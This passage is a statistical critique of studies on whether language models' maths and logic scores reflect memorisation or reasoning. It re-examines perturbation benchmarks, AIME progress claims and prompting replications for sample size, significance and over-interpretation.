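The simple versions are the better test of memorisation, and the paper mentions the most informative result only briefly. Huang and colleagues took problems from both the training split of MATH, which developers use to train models, and the test split.

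| Percent correct | Training split, original | Training split, simple version | Test split, original | Test split, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 models | 55.9 | 51.7 | 51.2 | 51.1 |
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |

Scores fall by an average of 4.2 points on problems from the training split and 0.1 points on those from the test split. MetaMath-13B accounts for some of this gap, but without it the average falls are still 3.0 and 0.3 points. MetaMath-13B's scores drop by 25 points on the training split and rise slightly on the test split, a difference of about five standard errors between the two changes. Harder arithmetic in the new versions would have lowered its scores on both splits, so memorisation is the natural explanation for this model. Testing the average over all 18 models for significance would require the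 results for each question.

### Large falls, small falls and a misleading gap

In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) report some of the largest and smallest drops in accuracy in this literature. They tested 13 language models, using 56 GSM8K questions per experiment. In one experiment, they filled up to 90 percent of the model's input limit with unrelated encyclopedia pages, financial documents and news. Nine of the ten models in this experiment lost at least 39 percentage points, including Gemma-2-27b-it, which lost 84, and GPT-4o, which lost 62.5. The tenth, o1-preview, lost 3.6 points, or two questions.

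With 56 questions on each side of the comparison, the standard error of a difference is at most 9.4 percentage points. The nine large falls are all more than four times that, so they need no formal test. It is less clear whether poor reasoning caused them. The prompt put the question first and introduced the documents as context "you may find useful", so a model may have lost track of a short question in a very long input.

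The other experiments added an odd instruction (such as putting a colour before every adjective), some harmless extra details, or both. A model that gets about 95 percent of the originals right would have to get seven or eight fewer of the 56 questions right, a drop of about 13 points, for the difference to be significant. In 28 of the 39 results from these experiments, the drop was less than 14 points. GPT-4o's score did not change in two of the experiments and fell by one question in the third.

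The design made these small effects harder to detect than necessary. Chatziveroglou and colleagues drew a new set of 56 questions for each experiment, so readers can't compare results question by question, and a difference of two or three correct answers may only mean that one set was easier. Reusing the same 56 questions would have allowed that comparison without requiring more answers from the models.

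A benchmark can report a significance test for every model and still leave the size of the effect uncertain. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports a Wilcoxon p-value for each model at each setting of a filter on its generated variants. With no filter, Grok 3 loses 1.1 percent (p = 0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick loses 1.4 percent (p = 0.014). At the strictest setting, Grok 3 loses 14.0 percent (p = 0.0035). GPT-4.1 and three Llama models, which lose 1.4 to 4.8 percent without the filter, all lose between 12 and 14 percent at that setting. Such similar losses seem more likely to come from harder questions than from equal memorisation in all five models, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

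Some measures have names that assume a conclusion. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) counts a question as solved only if the model gets the original and all k new versions right. It defines the "reasoning gap" as the percentage by which this stricter score falls below the ordinary one.

Suppose a language model has a 75 percent chance of answering any version of any question correctly. Its perturbation effect is zero. With three new versions, the stricter score is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, and the reasoning gap is

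1 − 0.75³ = 0.58

or 58 percent. At 58 percent accuracy the gap would be 80 percent. By Huang and colleagues' account, the gaps the paper found on MATH ranged from 58 to 80 percent. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the gap smaller than in this example, so inconsistency probably doesn't explain all of it. But the measure can't distinguish a model that does worse on new versions from one that is merely unreliable on every version. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary accuracies, saw no such huge falls, and took this as a sign of progress in newer models. The different measure may explain part of the contrast.

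### A mixed model with 12 syllogisms

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, used generalized linear mixed models with a random intercept per item, which few evaluations do. A content effect is the advantage a reasoner gets when a conclusion's believability matches the argument's validity. One task was to judge whether a syllogism is valid. People often accept the invalid argument that all students read and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form with "are professors" in place of "write essays", because its conclusion is hard to believe.

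For most language models, the analysis covers 96 answers to 12 syllogisms. Chinchilla, an early model from DeepMind, was right 75 percent of the time when belief and logic agreed and 44 percent when they conflicted. The odds ratio is 3.9 (p = 0.002). The estimated variance between syllogisms is zero for Chinchilla, PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2.

An estimate of zero means that answers to the same syllogism were no more alike than answers to different ones. A variance can't be negative, so the fitting procedure stops at zero. The random intercept then does nothing, and the GLMM turns into an ordinary logistic regression that treats all 96 answers as independent. Chinchilla's figures correspond to 36 right answers out of 48 in one condition and 21 out of 48 in the other. The textbook formula for the standard error of a log odds ratio gives

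√( 1/36 + 1/12 + 1/21 + 1/27 ) = 0.44

which is exactly the standard error from the GLMM.

An estimate of zero within-item correlation doesn't establish that the 12 syllogisms are equally hard. With 12 groups of eight answers, a true correlation of 0.1 would still produce that estimate about one time in six. The GLMM also has no random slope, so it fits the same content effect for every syllogism. The claim holds up mainly because the effect is large and appears repeatedly. PaLM 2-M scored 85 percent when belief and logic agreed and 27 percent when they conflicted, while Flan-PaLM 2 scored 92 and 50 percent. The effect was significant in all five language models and in people.

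The random intercept makes a large difference in another task, the Wason selection task, where the reasoner sees four cards and chooses which two to turn over to check an if-then rule. Some rules are realistic, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, and others are arbitrary. Each of the 25 rules belongs to only one type, so differences in difficulty between rules don't cancel when the types are compared. For PaLM 2-L the estimated variance of the random intercept is 9.5, close to the 11.25 for Meta-Llama-3-8B on GSM-Symbolic. Realistic rules multiply PaLM 2-L's odds of a right answer by about 50 (p = 0.026), but the 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to roughly 1,600. Content has some effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. For PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2 the effect is just short of significance.

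On the easiest task, which asks what follows from a simple comparison, Chinchilla's estimated variance was 2,646. This estimate is no more believable than zero, because the data couldn't separate item difficulty from noise. The 156 answers came from 153 items, and nearly all were correct.

### Claims of progress on 30 questions

Claims of improvement have often rested on few questions. AIME, a popular benchmark taken from an American high-school mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each with different random seeds, which control the randomness in a model's choice of words. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on small benchmarks. Changing the hardware moved one model's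 AIME score by up to 8 points.

They then re-tested methods reported to improve such models, averaging ten runs on each AIME set. Several of these methods start with R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Before that further training, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7 percent on the 2024 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs.

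The p-values in the table come from the published means and standard deviations. The first treats the 30 problems as fixed, and the second treats them as a sample, assuming the true gain varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Method | Gain on AIME 2024 | p-value, fixed problems | p-value, sampled problems | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 points | 0.94 | 0.96 | −1.0 points |
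| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 8.0 |

Open-RS1's reported gains were 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. The re-run puts the gain on these 30 problems between about −5 and 5 points, which excludes the reported gains. This null result is far more informative than most of those in the GSM-Symbolic re-run.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust, significant gains over R1-Distill. They are right about DeepScaleR, since pooling the two AIME sets gives a p-value of about 0.01 even with the problems treated as a sample. They may be too harsh on other models, because one of their charts compares the improvements with the spread of R1-Distill's single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. STILL-3, which they describe as showing no significant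 improvement, did better on these 30 problems, but it is uncertain whether it would do better on another 30.

They also infer that FastCuRL overfits to older benchmarks because its gain on AIME 2025 wasn't significant. But a t-test on the published figures gives that 4.7-point gain a p-value of 0.03, which is significant at the 5% level. FastCuRL's two gains differ by 2.9 points, and the standard error of that difference is also 2.9 points even when the problems are treated as fixed, so the difference is no evidence of overfitting.

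Other claims of progress are well supported. OpenThinker, which was trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, scored 30.5 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3 percent for the instruction-tuned model it started from. The 18-point gain is about four standard errors when the problems are treated as a sample. On AIME 2025, the gain was 19 points.

### Prompting techniques tested again

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested five published claims about prompts, most of which concerned techniques meant to improve reasoning. They picked 150 sound questions from each of five benchmarks and gave all 750 to six language models, with and without each change to the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed average accuracy by 0 points (p = 0.8). Telling the model that it was an expert and adding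 emotional appeals each raised accuracy by about 1 point, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Emotional prompting was advertised as giving a relative improvement of 115 percent on a set of difficult tasks. Before any new experiment, Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the improvement from the published results as 4.4 percent. The larger figure came from picking the most successful of 11 emotional phrases.

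The exception was Re-Reading, a technique that repeats the question in the prompt. It significantly helped the two Llama 3 models, with χ² values of 13.1 and 19.4. Both results remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests (six models and six prompt conditions).

The null results are weaker evidence against the prompting techniques than they seem, because the chi-square test treats the answers with and without a technique as independent even though the questions are the same. With step-by-step prompting, Llama 3-70B answered 13 more of 150 questions correctly on one benchmark, and the chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.14. If 19 answers had changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing, would give 0.015.

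Low statistical power is another problem. Claude 3 Opus gained 2 points from Re-Reading, with χ² = 1.27. The square root of χ² is z, so the standard error is about 2/1.13 = 1.8 points, and the smallest gain the test could reliably detect is about 5 points. The test would usually have missed a real gain of 2.7 points, the average that the original study reported for GPT models.

The original gains from step-by-step prompting came from older models that tended to answer at once. By June 2024, when Vaugrante and colleagues ran their tests, many models wrote out their steps without being asked. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the step-by-step instruction and 931 with it, but its accuracy was almost the same. So the instruction no longer helped much, but this doesn't refute the earlier result for the older models.

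### From a score to a capability

Papers often make a single invalid inference from a sound result about scores to a claim about what language models are. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) states that many studies have shown that language models lack "true mathematical understanding" and only match complex patterns. Gulati and colleagues draw a similar but narrower conclusion, that many current models rely on memorised material "rather than genuine mathematical reasoning".

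An average drop in accuracy can't support a claim about every answer. On the Putnam variations, o1-preview still solved 43 percent of the problems, and the cause of its 8-point drop doesn't explain those correct answers. Even a model that clearly matches patterns may do so only some of the time. One hard version of a problem in *MATH-Perturb* asks for the smallest integer that satisfies an equation, where the original asked for all of them. In 20 attempts, o1-mini followed the new question and answered correctly 15 times, and matched the original pattern by listing every solution the other five times.

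In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, both people and language models performed better when the content was believable. Since people can reason, this effect doesn't prove that language models can't. People and models may make the same errors for different reasons, but accuracy scores can't show that.

The absence of a perturbation effect does not rule out memorisation either, because a memorised method may work on every version of a question. *MATH-Perturb* contains direct evidence of this, since o1-mini lost no accuracy on the simple versions but sometimes applied the old method to versions where it no longer worked. The model may also have seen the new versions during training. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which tests whether signals inside a language model reveal wrong solutions, points out that nobody can establish that reworked GSM8K questions are absent from the training data.

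Correct answers can also hide bad reasoning. On one Putnam problem, o1-preview had to find the largest integer m with a certain property. It argued that m is at most 2n, then gave n as the answer without ruling out the values in between. The answer is correct, so it gets full marks when only final answers are scored. Gulati and colleagues found such gaps in several of the model's solutions, so its score of 42 percent on the full benchmark overstates how often it could have proved its answers.

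A score is stronger evidence of a capability when rival explanations would lead to different scores. The two splits of MATH are useful because memorisation would cause a larger fall on the training split, while harder numbers would cause equal falls on both. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a similar change in comparative psychology. Early researchers relied on anecdotes about clever animals and over-interpreted behaviour that might have been a statistical fluke. Later researchers insisted on controlled, reproducible experiments.

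Declining to interpret a result is sometimes the right choice. *Auditing the Judge* measured how well models' judgments separated right solutions from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the problems were given new names and numbers, the largest change was a fall in one model's score from 0.873 to 0.783. The interval for that change, −0.208 to 0.016, includes zero. The paper reports the fall as "an observation we decline to interpret" and notes that a tighter estimate would require more templates, not more versions of each.

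### Older models and current ones

Most of this evidence comes from language models that are now old. The 20 models that Długosz and colleagues re-tested on GSM-Symbolic are all open and have at most 27 billion parameters. The strongest models in the two competition studies are o1-preview, o1-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0. The prompting experiments date from June 2024. We can't infer from these results how large the perturbation effect is in the leading systems of late 2026.

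Those systems have refuted the broadest claims of inability. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. A system that could only repeat solution steps from its training data would not have found that construction.

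Robustness is the rate at which a system still answers routine questions correctly after someone rewords them. A proof doesn't measure that rate, because people hear about the conjectures that a system proves, and a checker can discard any number of failed attempts before one succeeds. A system could prove a famous conjecture and still get one reworded question in 50 wrong.

The few measurements on newer models suggest that irrelevant changes still have some effect. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images, using 48 equivalent question formats that differed in details such as whether options were labelled "A." or "(a)". GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6 and 71.8 percent and GPT-5.2-nano between 57.2 and 61.4. A range of 4.2 points over 48 formats corresponds to a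 standard deviation of only about one point, and GPT-5.2-mini, the larger model, scored higher in every format. Some older models varied far more, one by nearly 50 points between two formats. Rosenthal and colleagues trace much of the instability to the way software splits the option labels into tokens, which has nothing to do with reasoning.

Fang and colleagues found that irrelevant facts about a user shifted the steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out by 0.77 to 0.90 standard deviations of the variation that meaningless additions cause. Their questions have no correct answer, so the result shows a change in stated reasoning, not a loss of accuracy. In the 2026 re-run of NoOp, where the questions did have correct answers, clearly irrelevant clauses lowered newer models' accuracy by at most 2 points.

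We should also expect a small fall in points near the top of the scale, whether or not a model has become more robust. If a model gets 98 percent of the originals right, halving its odds of a correct answer lowers its score by only about 2 points. With 100 templates and the same within-template correlation as before, the smallest detectable fall would be about 2.5 points, so GSM-Symbolic would usually not detect this one.
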